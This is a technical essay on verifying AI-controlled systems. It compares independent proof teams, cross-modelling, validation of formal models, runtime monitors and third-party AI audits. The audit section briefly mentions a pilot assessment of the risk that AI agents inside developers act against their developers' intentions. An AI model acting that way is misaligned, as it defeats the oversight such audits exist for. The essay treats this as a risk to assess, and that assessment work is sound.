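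The seventh team counted how many independent faults had to coincide before an accident could happen, instead of estimating how often accidents would occur. By this measure, a failure of the ship unloading arm was among the least likely accidents, whereas four of the other six teams ranked it among the most likely. Lauridsen and colleagues point out that counting barriers without considering their strength gives a poor picture of risk. Formal models that produce only yes-or-no results have the same limitation.

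### How much of this applies to AI

Many of the causes of disagreement have direct counterparts in models of AI systems. Pipe lengths and hours of use correspond to assumptions in the environment model, and the meaning of "catastrophic rupture" corresponds to part of the specification. Failure rates from handbooks resemble the measured error rates in the TaxiNet study, but most proofs don't include such rates.

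Proofs should also be easier to reconcile than risk estimates, because replaying a counterexample can settle a contradiction. The ammonia teams had no such test, so a large gap could remain even after they agreed on the basic facts. But risk estimates show how far apart two teams are, whereas verdicts of "safe" and "unsafe" don't show whether the models differ by half a metre of stopping distance or one omits a car entirely. The 44-fold gap therefore can't be used to predict how often verification teams would disagree.

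Learned systems are harder to analyse than chemical plants in some ways and easier in others. Pipes and pumps have failure records going back decades, and analysts can study them one at a time. A newly trained network has no such record, and its neurons don't have separate functions as pumps do. Digital control systems are a closer comparison, and the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Digital I&C PSA* (2024) compares ways of modelling them in risk assessments, but engineers design their software deliberately. But every team can receive an exact copy of a network and run it millions of times, whereas the ammonia teams had to rely largely on documents.

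ASSURANCE compared the teams' results with each other and not with a record of accidents at the plant, so the differences between their results can't show which team was closest to the truth. In the more recent *Pressure-liquefied ammonia jet dispersion*, 21 independent teams modelled only one part of the problem, how ammonia spreads through the air, but their results could be compared with measurements of the same releases from field trials in the 1980s and 1990s. Simulator runs and track tests could provide a similar check for models of a driving network.

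The three phases of the human reliability exercise would also suit the missing trial, in which independent teams verify one AI system. In the first round, each team would receive the frozen network and a description of its task in English. In the second, all teams would use the same specification, and in the third they would also share an environment model and rules of meaning. If a team's verdict changed between rounds, the organisers would know which choice had mattered. The teams would have to submit each round's verdict before seeing anyone else's, which the recalculation in ASSURANCE did not require.

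## Cross-modelling: finding out why two models disagree

Several fields have their own version of cross-modelling, which is not a standard term. Researchers who simulate markets or epidemics run two models on the same case to see whether the results match, which they call "docking" or aligning the models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, all the versions run side by side, and the system acts on the majority output. Cross-modelling differs in that its purpose is to find mistakes rather than outvote them. The closest relative is corroborative verification, which Webster, Western and colleagues (2016) tried out on a robot in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*.

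### A robot that hands over a table leg

BERT 2, a humanoid robot at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, helps a person assemble a table. It picks up a table leg, holds it out, and lets go once its sensors indicate that the person is looking at the leg, has a hand on it and is pulling. Webster and colleagues set a target of 95% successful handovers in a factory and 60% in a research laboratory. They estimated the success rate by writing a formal model from which a program calculates probabilities, running the robot's real code in a physics simulation, and having ten volunteers take the leg ten times each.

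| Method | First estimate | After corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Formal model | 99.9995% | 88.0% |
| Simulation | 80% (80 of 100) | 87.8% (439 of 500) |
| Volunteers | 88% (88 of 100) | No change |

At first the formal model met the factory target and the other two methods missed it. All three met the laboratory target from the start, so a yes-or-no check against that target would have hidden the disagreement.

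Part of the difference came from dropped legs. The simulated robot dropped the leg in 20% of attempts, while the formal model did not include drops at all. When the team had the real robot grasp and carry the leg 100 times, it dropped the leg three times, so the simulation overestimated drops and the formal model was wrong to leave them out.

The other error was harder to spot. When the team put the measured sensor error rates into the formal model, the success rate stayed at almost 100%. In the model, the robot kept taking fresh readings for up to 100 seconds, so one wrong reading hardly mattered. But the team had measured how many handovers a sensor spoiled, not how many readings it got wrong. They changed the model so that each sensor decides once per handover, then added the 2% drop rate from the volunteer trials and a 0.2% chance that the motion-planning software crashes:

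```
pressure sensor × location sensor × grip × software
0.929 × 0.969 × 0.98 × 0.998 ≈ 0.880
```

The software crash had appeared once in 500 simulated handovers and never in the trials. If its true rate is 1 in 500, 100 trials would miss it about 82% of the time.

The close match at the end overstates the simulator's accuracy, as Webster and colleagues acknowledge, because the team had tuned both models to failure rates from the trials. The comparison was more useful for exposing errors and for overturning the formal model's result on the factory target.

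They left some disagreements on other requirements unresolved. One rule required the robot to hand over the leg if the person was ready. It held in all 446 simulated cases that tested it, but in only 88 of 98 trials. The simulation counted a person as ready when the sensors detected that they were ready, so a sensor error could never break the rule. In the trials, observers judged whether the person was ready. Another rule limited the speed of the robot's hand within 10 centimetres of a person. The simulated person never came that close, so the simulation never tested this rule.

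### A procedure for comparing two models

Webster and colleagues list three possible causes of disagreement: the model of the system, the model of the requirement, and the tool. For AI systems it helps to divide the first into environment, semantics and system version, because each calls for a different remedy. An auditor with two opposite verdicts could proceed as follows:

1. Fix the version of the system and the claim.
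2. Have the teams model the system separately, and collect their verdicts before they talk to each other.
3. Put both teams' assumptions in one table.
4. Replay each counterexample in the other team's model, then on the real system.
5. Exchange one assumption at a time until the verdict flips.
6. Classify the cause.

Take an invented warehouse robot whose neural network spots people and applies the brakes. The auditor gives two teams the same network file and records its checksum, a number that changes if anyone alters the file. The claim is that a robot moving at 2 metres per second never hits a person who steps out 2 metres ahead, where a hit means contact while the robot is still moving. Team A answers "safe" and Team B answers "unsafe". Their assumptions are:

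| Assumption | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before the brakes act | 0.1 s | 0.3 s |
| The person | Stands still | May walk towards the robot at 0.5 m/s |
| Braking | 2 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| Time | Continuous | Steps of 0.1 s |

In Team B's counterexample, the person walks towards the robot, the brakes act after 0.3 seconds, and the robot hits the person at 0.8 metres per second. The replay fails immediately in Team A's model because people can't walk in it, which is why the two verdicts differ.

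Next, the auditor replays the event on the real robot, with a foam dummy on a rail. The robot hits the dummy at about 0.6 metres per second. If the robot had stopped in time, the auditor would need to check that the brakes took 0.3 seconds in that run before calling the counterexample spurious.

The test refutes the claim for people who walk towards the robot, but it doesn't show which of Team A's assumptions was responsible. For that, the auditor exchanges assumptions and calculates how far apart the robot and the person must start:

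| Model | Distance needed | Verdict at 2 m |
|---|---|---|
| Team A's | 1.20 m | Safe |
| Team A's, with B's delay | 1.60 m | Safe |
| Team A's, with B's walking person | 1.75 m | Safe |
| Team A's, with B's time steps | 1.30 m | Safe |
| Team B's | 2.35 m | Unsafe |
| Team B's, with A's delay | 1.85 m | Safe |
| Team B's, with A's standing person | 1.70 m | Safe |
| Team B's, with A's continuous time | 2.25 m | Unsafe |

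No single change flips Team A's verdict, but either of two changes flips Team B's, because the collision requires both the longer delay and the walking person. An auditor who started only from Team A's model might have concluded that neither mattered. Making the exchanges in both directions is therefore useful. With three differences, this takes six runs, while trying every combination takes eight. With ten differences, it takes 20 runs, while trying every combination takes 1,024.

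The environment model causes the disagreement here. The time steps add 10 centimetres, which doesn't change the verdict at this speed. At 1.8 metres per second they would decide it, because Team B's model would need 2.04 metres with them and 1.95 without.

Other causes leave different traces:

| Cause | How the auditor recognises it |
|---|---|
| Tool | The verdicts still differ when both tools get the same model and specification |
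| Semantics | The verdict flips when the time step or the rounding changes |
| Specification | Both models permit the event, but only one team counts it as a failure |
| Environment | One model rules out something that happens in the counterexample |
| System version | The teams' copies of the network give different outputs for the same input |

If money or computing power runs out before the disagreement is explained, Webster and colleagues suggest falling back on a statement that every result supports. If three methods put a system's reliability at 92%, 98% and 93%, that statement is "at least 92%". Their own first estimates would have given "at least 80%", which is consistent with what the volunteers experienced. The method doesn't help when the results are just "safe" and "unsafe".

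### Why "unsafe" is easier to settle

An auditor can test an "unsafe" verdict by replaying the counterexample, but a "safe" verdict offers no single run to replay.

Some verifiers therefore produce a certificate, a record of the proof that a much simpler program can check. Suppose two values inside a network always satisfy x ≤ 1 and y ≤ 2x, and a violation would require y ≥ 3. The certificate could consist of two multipliers, 2 and 1. Adding twice the first inequality to the second gives y ≤ 2, which rules out the violation. The checker only has to do this arithmetic, even though the verifier may have needed a long search to find the multipliers.

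One such argument is seldom enough to verify a whole network, because the proof may have to split into two cases at each neuron. Thirty neurons allow about a billion combinations of cases. Good verifiers rule out most of them in large groups, but the certificate can still be enormous.

Contests for tools that verify ordinary software use a related idea. In SV-COMP, the best-known contest, tools back up their verdicts with witnesses, which separate programs called validators check. A violation witness describes the route to the error so that a validator can find it again. A correctness witness usually lists invariants, but the validator still has to prove that they hold and are enough to rule out the error, so the witness is more a set of hints than a full proof. The stopping condition in the Karlsruhe team's highway proof is an invariant of this sort, which is hard to think of but much easier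 to check once written down.

Certificates and witnesses can rule out the tool as the cause of a disagreement, but they can't show that the model is accurate. Team A could have supplied a flawless certificate for the warehouse robot even if its model was wrong.

### One lane-change module under three methods

*On Provably Correct Decision-Making for Automated Driving* (Selvaraj, 2020) describes a comparison of three formal methods on industrial code. The driving-software company Zenuity was developing a module to manage lane changes, and it required that the car always move to the side it had indicated. An earlier study had found that the car could signal right, check the traffic on the right, and then move left. Selvaraj and two co-authors used the three methods to test a stricter form of the requirement.

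| Method | What they built | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supremica | A state machine with about 1.5 million reachable states | Unsafe | A counterexample of 43 events |
| TLA+ | A 250-line mathematical description | Unsafe | A counterexample of 5 steps |
| SPARK | A rewritten program with conditions attached to its procedures | Unknown | Several conditions that the tools could not prove |

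Supremica can check whether a system ever gets stuck, so the researchers modelled a lane change to the wrong side as a dead end. The TLA+ checker instead searched all the reachable states for one that broke the rule. The two counterexamples differ in length partly because several events in Supremica can be a single step in TLA+.

SPARK tries to prove that each procedure meets its conditions. A single condition for the whole module was not enough, so the researchers added more. The tools proved most of these, but not the one about the indicated side. Such a failure can mean that the code is wrong or that the other conditions are too weak, and finding out which would have taken more manual work. Selvaraj thinks it would have been better to break the requirement down into conditions before writing the code. SPARK does have an advantage with errors such as division by zero, which would be awkward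 to include in the other two models.

SPARK's "unknown" is compatible with the two "unsafe" verdicts, but those two are not fully independent, because the same people translated the same code by hand both times and could have misread it in the same way. This hardly matters when a method finds a counterexample, because someone can replay it in the original code. If both methods had returned "safe", a shared misreading could have gone unnoticed. *Safety Proofs for Automated Driving using Formal Methods* (Selvaraj, 2022) later presented ways to catch modelling errors that make a faulty design look safe, and a method for deriving models from code automatically.

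### How much agreement is worth

The classic evidence on whether independent teams make the same mistakes comes from N-version programming. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification and were not allowed to discuss it with each other. Once a program had passed the required 200 tests, the researchers ran it on a million random cases and compared its output with a trusted reference program's.

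Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases, and eight failed together on two of those. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that if failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 cases.

About half the faults involved more than one program. One part of the task was to determine whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson blame gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry, not the specification. Separating the programmers didn't prevent the shared mistake, because people who have never met can find the same thing difficult.

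Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students objected that the experiment was a small classroom exercise with too little testing. Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson point out that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments, where the critics had published failure rates. The critics had also cited a study in which identical faults were rare. Knight and Leveson answer that different faults can still make programs fail on the same input, and that the study never tested for this statistically. They add that a later NASA project, whose team included one of the critics, reached the same conclusion they had.

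The reply comes from one side of the dispute, but it has the better argument about independence because it rests on a direct test. *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, a later paper by Cai, Vouk and Lyu, who had been one of the critics, still describes the correlation of faults as debatable.

Extra versions can still be useful when their failures are correlated. In Knight and Leveson's data, a single program failed on about 700 cases in a million on average, and a majority vote of three failed on about 40. If the failures had been independent, the vote would have failed on about one in a million.

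Programs written by AI show the same pattern. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. It found 429 cases of joint failure, where 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently, and traced many of them to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve language models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independence would have allowed, and less than 30% when all the programs came from the same model. Anyone who asks one language model for five formal models of a system should probably expect those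 formal models to share errors too.

A simple calculation shows what correlation does to a safety verdict. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 systems are unsafe, that each team wrongly passes 10% of the unsafe ones, and that safe systems always pass. If the teams' errors are independent, both pass the same unsafe system 1% of the time. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the probability is

```
0.1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.055
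```

| Who must pass the system | Unsafe systems passed | All systems passed | Chance that a passed system is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One team | 20 | 820 | 2.4% |
| Two teams, independent errors | 2 | 802 | 0.25% |
| Two teams, errors correlated at 0.5 | 11 | 811 | 1.4% |

An independent second team removes about nine tenths of the remaining risk, while a correlated one removes less than half. The correlated teams also disagree less often, giving opposite verdicts on 18 systems compared with 36 for the independent teams, so a low rate of disagreement can be a bad sign.

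The 0.5 is only an illustration, because nobody appears to have measured this correlation for teams that build formal models. It is unlikely to be zero when teams work from the same material, as they did in the highway case.

The table of assumptions is therefore useful even when two teams agree. In the warehouse example, both teams assumed that the robot brakes at 2 metres per second squared. If Team B had also assumed that people stand still, both would have answered "safe". But on a wet floor where the robot brakes at only 1 metre per second squared, it needs 2.2 metres to stop, even with Team A's short delay. A brake test on a wet floor would reveal this, but comparing the two models would not, because both use the same braking figure.

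## Checking a formal model against the system it describes

Comparing models exposes only the assumptions on which they differ. To find a false assumption they share, such as the braking figure in the warehouse example, someone has to check the models against the system they describe.

### Seven proofs and one wrong sensor model

In *Case Study*, Ivanov and colleagues (2019) trained neural networks to steer a small racing car around a corner between two hallways. The car detects the walls with LiDAR, which measures distances with lasers. For seven networks, they proved that the car never comes within 0.3 metres of a wall during a seven-second run. They then tested the networks on the car in a real hallway of the same dimensions.

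The real hallway had reflective surfaces. When one deflected a ray, the sensor reported open space where there was a wall. The team ran each network ten times with most of these surfaces covered and ten times with them exposed.

| Networks | Runs without a crash, surfaces covered | Runs without a crash, surfaces exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Two proved safe, trained with one learning method | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
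| Five proved safe, trained with another method | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Four that the verifier could not prove safe | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |

All seven proofs relied on the same LiDAR model, which leaves out reflections. Another team using that model could have confirmed every verdict, including those for the two networks that crashed in 18 of 20 runs. To reproduce the problem in simulation, the original team deleted five rays near the corner, and one of the two networks then got through safely only 24% of the time. A later study of the same car, *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023), also attributes the gap between the model and the car to reflected rays.

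When the surfaces were covered, the networks with proofs avoided a crash in 91% of runs and the networks without proofs in 90%. These results don't quite support Ivanov and colleagues' conclusion that verification correlated strongly with safe driving in those runs.

### Stepping through the model

A model that permits fewer events is easier to prove safe, so a modeller who forgets to include people walking may get a "safe" verdict sooner. One safeguard is to check that the model permits the events it should. In animation, an analyst steps through the model and sees at each point what can happen next. The analyst can save the run as a scenario, and a program can replay it after every change to the model. *IVOIRE Deliverable 1.1* (2022), a project report on validating formal models, compares these saved runs to the tests that programmers use. It also describes coverage checks, which look for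 parts of a model that no run reaches.

An analyst who animated Team A's warehouse model would look for a step in which the person walks towards the robot and find none. But animation misses whatever nobody thinks to try. For example, an analyst who has never considered wet floors won't look for weak braking.

Mashkoor, Leuschel and Egyed (2021), in *Validation Obligations*, propose a way to organise these checks. A validation obligation ties a requirement to a model and a task that must succeed on that model. For the warehouse robot, the list might include:

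| Requirement | Task |
|---|---|
| The model covers people who approach the robot | Replay a scenario in which a person walks towards it |
| The robot can resume work after stopping | Find a run in which it stops and later moves again |
| The robot never hits a person | Prove this for every run |

The first two tasks show that something can happen, which a safety proof never does. Some tasks need human judgement, such as a warehouse manager's opinion on whether an animated run looks realistic. Obligations can also expose conflicts between requirements. *Application of Validation Obligations to Security Concerns* (2022) points out that if two requirements contradict each other and the engineers have translated both correctly, one of the tasks will fail.

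Mashkoor and colleagues used the approach to model a European train control standard and found about 40 issues in the requirements document, which its publishers have since updated. This is good evidence that the process finds real errors, but there was no comparison group, so it doesn't show how many of them ordinary modelling would have missed. An engineer who misreads a requirement can also build that misreading into both the model and the task.

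### How a faulty controller can pass a proof

A model can permit many behaviours and still exclude the cases that matter. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this with a car that must stop for stationary obstacles. In each control cycle, the sensors report an obstacle's position, the driving software requests an acceleration, and a safety controller either accepts the request or brakes. The model assumes that the obstacle is never too close for the car to stop, which seems fair because no controller can avoid an obstacle that appears directly in front of a moving car.

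The safety controller in this model is faulty because it checks only that the car won't pass the obstacle during the next cycle, not whether the car could still stop afterwards. Suppose the car is stationary with an obstacle 1 metre ahead. A cycle lasts 1 second, and the car can accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared and brake at 3.

1. The driving software requests an acceleration of 1.8. Even at 2, the car would travel only 1 metre, so the controller accepts.
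2. One second later the car has moved 0.9 metres and is travelling at 1.8 metres per second. It needs 1.8² / 6 = 0.54 metres to stop but has only 0.1.
3. The model now applies its assumption again. An obstacle 0.1 metres ahead is too close, so the model permits only obstacles at least 0.54 metres ahead.

In effect, the stationary obstacle has moved out of the way. The car never passes it, and the theorem prover KeYmaera X confirms that the controller is safe. Selvaraj and colleagues call this an exploiting controller.

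Their test is to ask whether the obstacle could stay where it is in every situation the proof's invariant allows. The original invariant, that the car has not passed the obstacle, fails this test. A stronger invariant, that the car can still stop in time, passes, but the faulty controller doesn't preserve it, so the proof fails.

The same controller can also pass without being tested. Suppose the model also assumes that the driving software never requests an acceleration that would take the car further than its braking distance in one cycle. The car then stays short of the obstacle whatever the safety controller does. A simple vacuity check, which tests whether at least one run meets the requirement, doesn't catch this because such runs exist. Selvaraj and colleagues instead remove the controller from the model. If the proof still succeeds, it provides no evidence about the controller.

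A correct controller accepts a request only if the car could accelerate fully for one cycle and then stop. In the example, that takes 1 + 2² / 6 ≈ 1.67 metres, so the controller would brake. It passes both tests.

Analysts could run a similar check on a neural network by replacing it with one that always chooses the most dangerous action and running the verifier again. If the verdict is still "safe", they should find out why, though it isn't always a sign of error. For example, most of the cells that Akinwande and colleagues added to the braking study are safe even if the network never brakes, because drag stops the car. The safety proofs for those cells are valid, but they give no reason to trust the network.

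Selvaraj and colleagues proved that their tests work, but the tests detect only these two kinds of modelling error. Because the tests examine only the model, they can't show whether the real car brakes at 3 metres per second squared.

### Comparing the model with recordings

A "safe" verdict carries over to the real system if the model allows everything the system does (the one-direction rule). Conformance testing searches recorded behaviour for anything the model does not allow. The analyst checks whether the model allows the system to get from each measurement to the next.

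Suppose the warehouse robot records its speed while braking:

```
time (s)       0.0   0.1   0.2   0.3   0.4   0.5
speed (m/s)    2.0   1.9   1.8   1.7   1.6   1.5
```

In the recording, the robot loses 0.1 metres per second at each step. Both teams assumed a loss of 0.2 in their models, so their shared assumption is wrong.

Checking one step at a time can miss a persistent error when sensor readings are imprecise. If each speed reading can be wrong by 0.05 metres per second in either direction, the robot could have lost the required 0.2 in any single step, so every step passes. But over the whole half-second it can have lost at most 0.6 metres per second, and the models require 1.0.

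Conformance testing would quickly have exposed the mismatch in highway-env, because a recording could show the car speeding up after the command "slower". But it can't find a problem that doesn't appear in the recordings. For example, recordings from the racing car's hallway with the surfaces covered would have contained few reflections. Conformance testing also doesn't detect a model that permits too much behavior. Such a model leads to spurious counterexamples, so replaying counterexamples on the real system is a better check for this problem.

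### Monitoring the controller

A runtime monitor makes similar checks while the system is operating. The ModelPlex method derives such a monitor from a verified model and proves that the monitor is correct. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) presents ModelPlex as a way to transfer a safety proof from a model to a real system.

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* illustrates the idea with a deliberately simple car. The car is at position p on a line and must keep p above 0. Its controller sets the velocity v directly and makes a new decision at least every T seconds. A chosen velocity passes the monitor only if

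```
p + T·v > 0
```

Suppose p is 10 metres and T is 0.5 seconds. A velocity of −15 metres per second passes, because 10 − 7.5 = 2.5. A velocity of −25 metres per second fails, because 10 − 12.5 = −2.5, so a fallback such as stopping replaces it.

This one check is enough because the velocity stays constant between decisions. The car's lowest position is therefore at the start or the end of the interval, and both are above 0. The next decision also starts from a position above 0, so the same argument applies to every later interval. The full monitor also checks that the decision doesn't change the car's position and that it resets the clock that measures T.

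The monitor needs only the controller's inputs and outputs, so it works even if nobody has analysed the network that produces the outputs. The Karlsruhe team added such a monitor to its first highway network, which had crashed on almost every simulated trip behind a braking car. With the monitor, the network had no crashes in 1,000 such trips.

### Monitoring the world

A permitted decision can still end badly if the world doesn't behave as modelled. Suppose the simple car's controller chooses −15 metres per second and the monitor permits it, but the car moves at −21. After half a second, the car is at 10 − 10.5 = −0.5. Catching this requires a separate check that compares the car's actual movement with the movement the model permits. By the time that check fails, the car may already have crossed the line.

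*Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) proves results about both bad decisions and departures from the model. A fallback can replace a bad decision before it takes effect. But a departure from the model can be detected only through its physical effects, and the fallback is guaranteed to work only if it intervenes when the departure begins.

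One remedy is to build a margin into the model. If the model allows the true velocity to differ from the chosen one by up to 6 metres per second, the check becomes p + T·(v − 6) > 0. This check rejects −15 in advance, but it does so even when the true velocity would match the chosen one.

*A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (2019) measured how often each kind of check fails. Four automatic controllers drove a simulated car around three courses, and one failed to complete the course with wide, fast curves. In the completed drives, failure rates were 0.1% to 4.7% for the controller check and about 4% to 66% for the check on the car's motion. Rates were highest on the fast curves, where the controllers had trouble following the modelled path.

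The car never broke its safety rule, which was to respect the speed limit at each waypoint. But on the fast curves the full guarantee did not apply about two thirds of the time, so the proof can't explain the car's good record there. A low failure rate for the controller check is therefore weak evidence that the model matches reality.

As Selvaraj and colleagues note, monitoring the world would also come too late for the exploiting controller, because the monitor would report the broken assumption only after the car had accelerated towards the obstacle. Even a timely alarm doesn't settle how to respond. In *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) give the example of a monitor that detects weak brakes but can't determine whether the vehicle should brake earlier, stop altogether or drive only in less hazardous conditions.

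### Is it the same network?

Even if all these checks succeed, the verdict may not apply when the developer deploys a different network from the one the team verified. Retraining with the same data and code produces a different network if the developer uses a different seed, the number that determines the random choices in training.

Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks with different seeds to recognise handwritten digits and another ten to detect frost in images of Mars. For each network, they counted how many of 100 test images the verifier α,β-CROWN could prove robust within five minutes per image. An image is robust if no change to its pixels within a set limit alters the network's answer.

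| Task | Largest change per pixel | Average share proved robust | Standard deviation across networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| Digits | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| Digits | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0005 | 67.5% | 4.9 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

At a limit of 0.007, a digit network one standard deviation above the average would have about 83% of its images proved robust, while one a standard deviation below would have about 25%. An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed these differences, because the networks' accuracy hardly varied. Its standard deviation was 0.057 points for digits and 0.198 for frost.

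Picking the network with the best score doesn't solve the problem. Le and Cao split the 100 images in half and correlated the networks' scores on the two halves. The correlation was at least 0.966 for digits but fell as low as 0.311 for frost, so a frost network that scores well on one set of images may do no better than average on another.

The study is small, with one network design and ten seeds per task. Training stopped when a network reached a set accuracy, so the networks may have trained for different lengths of time. The verifier may have run out of time on some images, so a missing proof does not necessarily mean the network can fail on that image. Some of the variation may therefore reflect how hard the networks are to verify.

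A matching checksum shows that two network files are identical, but it doesn't check the surrounding software. A difference in the code that rescales a camera image or turns the network's output into a braking force can change the system's behaviour even when the network files match. The auditor should also run the deployed system on a fixed set of inputs and compare its outputs with those of the verified version. Small differences can come from rounding.

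### A validation protocol

The following protocol combines these checks. Whoever relies on the verdict should agree on the thresholds before seeing any results, because otherwise a team can loosen a tolerance until the recordings fit the model.

| Step | What to record | Threshold to set beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Checksums of the network and surrounding code, and outputs for fixed inputs | Checksums identical, outputs within a stated rounding error |
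| Scenarios | Each requirement, its task and the result | Every task succeeds |
| Vacuity | The verdict with the controller removed | Any "safe" verdict has a written explanation |
| Conformance | Runs that the modellers have not seen, with the conditions | Number of runs, sensor tolerance, permitted violations |
| Monitoring | Failures of the controller check and the world check, separately | The failure rate at which the verdict is suspended |

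The support for these steps varies. The seed study directly supports the identity step, and the racing car shows why real runs are needed. The vacuity tests and the controller monitor rest on mathematical proof, within the limits of their models. The case for validation obligations comes mainly from the people who proposed them. Choosing the scenarios, the permitted number of violations and the failure rate that suspends a verdict takes judgement, and these choices should depend on how much harm a failure could do.

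To claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of runs depart from the model, a team needs about 300 runs without a departure, or about 3,000 for fewer than 0.1%. These must be separate runs under the expected conditions. A thousand measurements from one drive on a dry floor count as one run, because the floor is the same throughout.

After deployment, the one-direction rule helps to decide which changes void a "safe" verdict:

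| Change | Proof about a particular network | Proof about a monitored controller |
|---|---|---|
| Developer retrains the network | Void | Stands if the monitor and fallback are unchanged |
| Brakes change but stay within the modelled range | Stands | Stands |
| Brakes become weaker than the model allows | Void | Void |
| Decisions take longer than the model allows | Void | Void |
| Requirement becomes stricter | Void | Void |

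If a proof is void, the team needs a new one, but the system has not necessarily become unsafe. Unannounced changes, such as worn tyres or a new reflective wall, are harder to handle, and a rising failure rate in the world check may be the first sign of them. Leahy and colleagues regard it as an open problem to tell whether a system has left the conditions it was designed for or the model misdescribed those conditions from the start. In the first case, the operator may only need to return the system to its intended conditions, but in the second the team has to correct the model and repeat the proof.

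## What this means for third-party audits of AI

Outside auditors now examine AI systems at several large developers. They mostly test language models and review internal documents, and they make little use of formal models. The evidence about conflicting proofs applies directly to small control networks, but only by analogy to the language models these auditors usually test.

### Who audits, and with what access

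METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, carries out many of the published assessments. METR says it has piloted them with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. All except Amazon took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents working inside the companies will act against their developers' intentions.

Anthropic has since let auditors into its offices. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access" and was also working with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR staff use company equipment and internal tools, but that Anthropic can make them redact certain sensitive findings.

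Other developers have also promised outside audits. Executives of six companies signed an agreement with President Trump in September 2026, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). It says each company should have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess whether its safety controls work, and a board committee should receive the auditor's reports. The accord is voluntary and not legally binding.

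### What the rules ask for

None of the main rules and proposals requires a developer to build a formal model or to get a second independent answer to the same question.

The closest standard is ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), which sets out how to select, apply and manage formal methods for proving robustness properties of neural networks. It is written for people who have already decided to use such methods. Robustness is also usually an open-loop property, meaning that it doesn't account for how the network's outputs affect its later inputs.

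The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is still writing its rules on AI. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reports that the agency planned a second proposal for 2026, which would apply a general AI framework to individual areas of aviation. According to EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the work builds on an earlier concept paper on machine learning. The concept paper mentions formal methods as one possible way to verify a trained network and lets the applicant choose another.

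The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, covers the most capable models. Companies that sign it agree to have qualified independent evaluators test such a model, unless it is similar to or safer than one already assessed, or the company searches for a suitable evaluator and finds none. The code's examples of test methods include question sets, simulations and red-teaming (trying to make a model misbehave), but not formal proofs.

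Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants binding rules in the United States. In June 2026 he called for mandatory testing for risks related to cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he suggests a law based on five principles, including "testing and auditing" and "embedded evaluators". A company might then be examined by both outside auditors and embedded evaluators, who would not necessarily be answering the same question. None of the five principles concerns formal models.

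### Small control networks

An auditor can ask for a proof when a network brakes a car or steers an aircraft. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain why tests alone are not enough for the most critical systems. If all anyone knows about a system is that it has run for n hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is about one half. Airliners have to keep catastrophic failures to roughly one in a billion hours. Testing for a billion hours would take about 115,000 years, or more than a century with a thousand copies running at once.

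Good engineering arguments can reduce the amount of testing needed. If engineers are already 95% confident that a design contains no dangerous faults, n hours of testing without a failure support a prediction of about 10n more failure-free hours. A manufacturer that expects 100,000 hours of use in the first year then needs only 10,000 hours of failure-free testing.

Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that a trained network qualifies for this reduction, because nobody understands its inner workings well enough to justify the 95% confidence. They prefer to guard the network with a simpler system. The monitor that the Karlsruhe team added to its highway network is such a guard, and the proof about that monitor could supply some of the missing confidence. But the monitor needs the positions of the other cars, and it may depend on a second neural network to get them.

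The proof also depends on its environment model. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, working out what to assume about the environment is often "the most difficult and fault-prone" part of engineering a system. The case reports support this with two problems that were not errors in a proof. The racing car crashed because its sensor model left out reflections, and the highway proof didn't fit the supplied agents because "slower" could make a car speed up.

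A robustness certificate would not have revealed either problem. Bak and Tran found collisions, so an auditor should still ask how the system behaves over time, even if the developer followed the ISO standard.

### Language models and the missing model of the world

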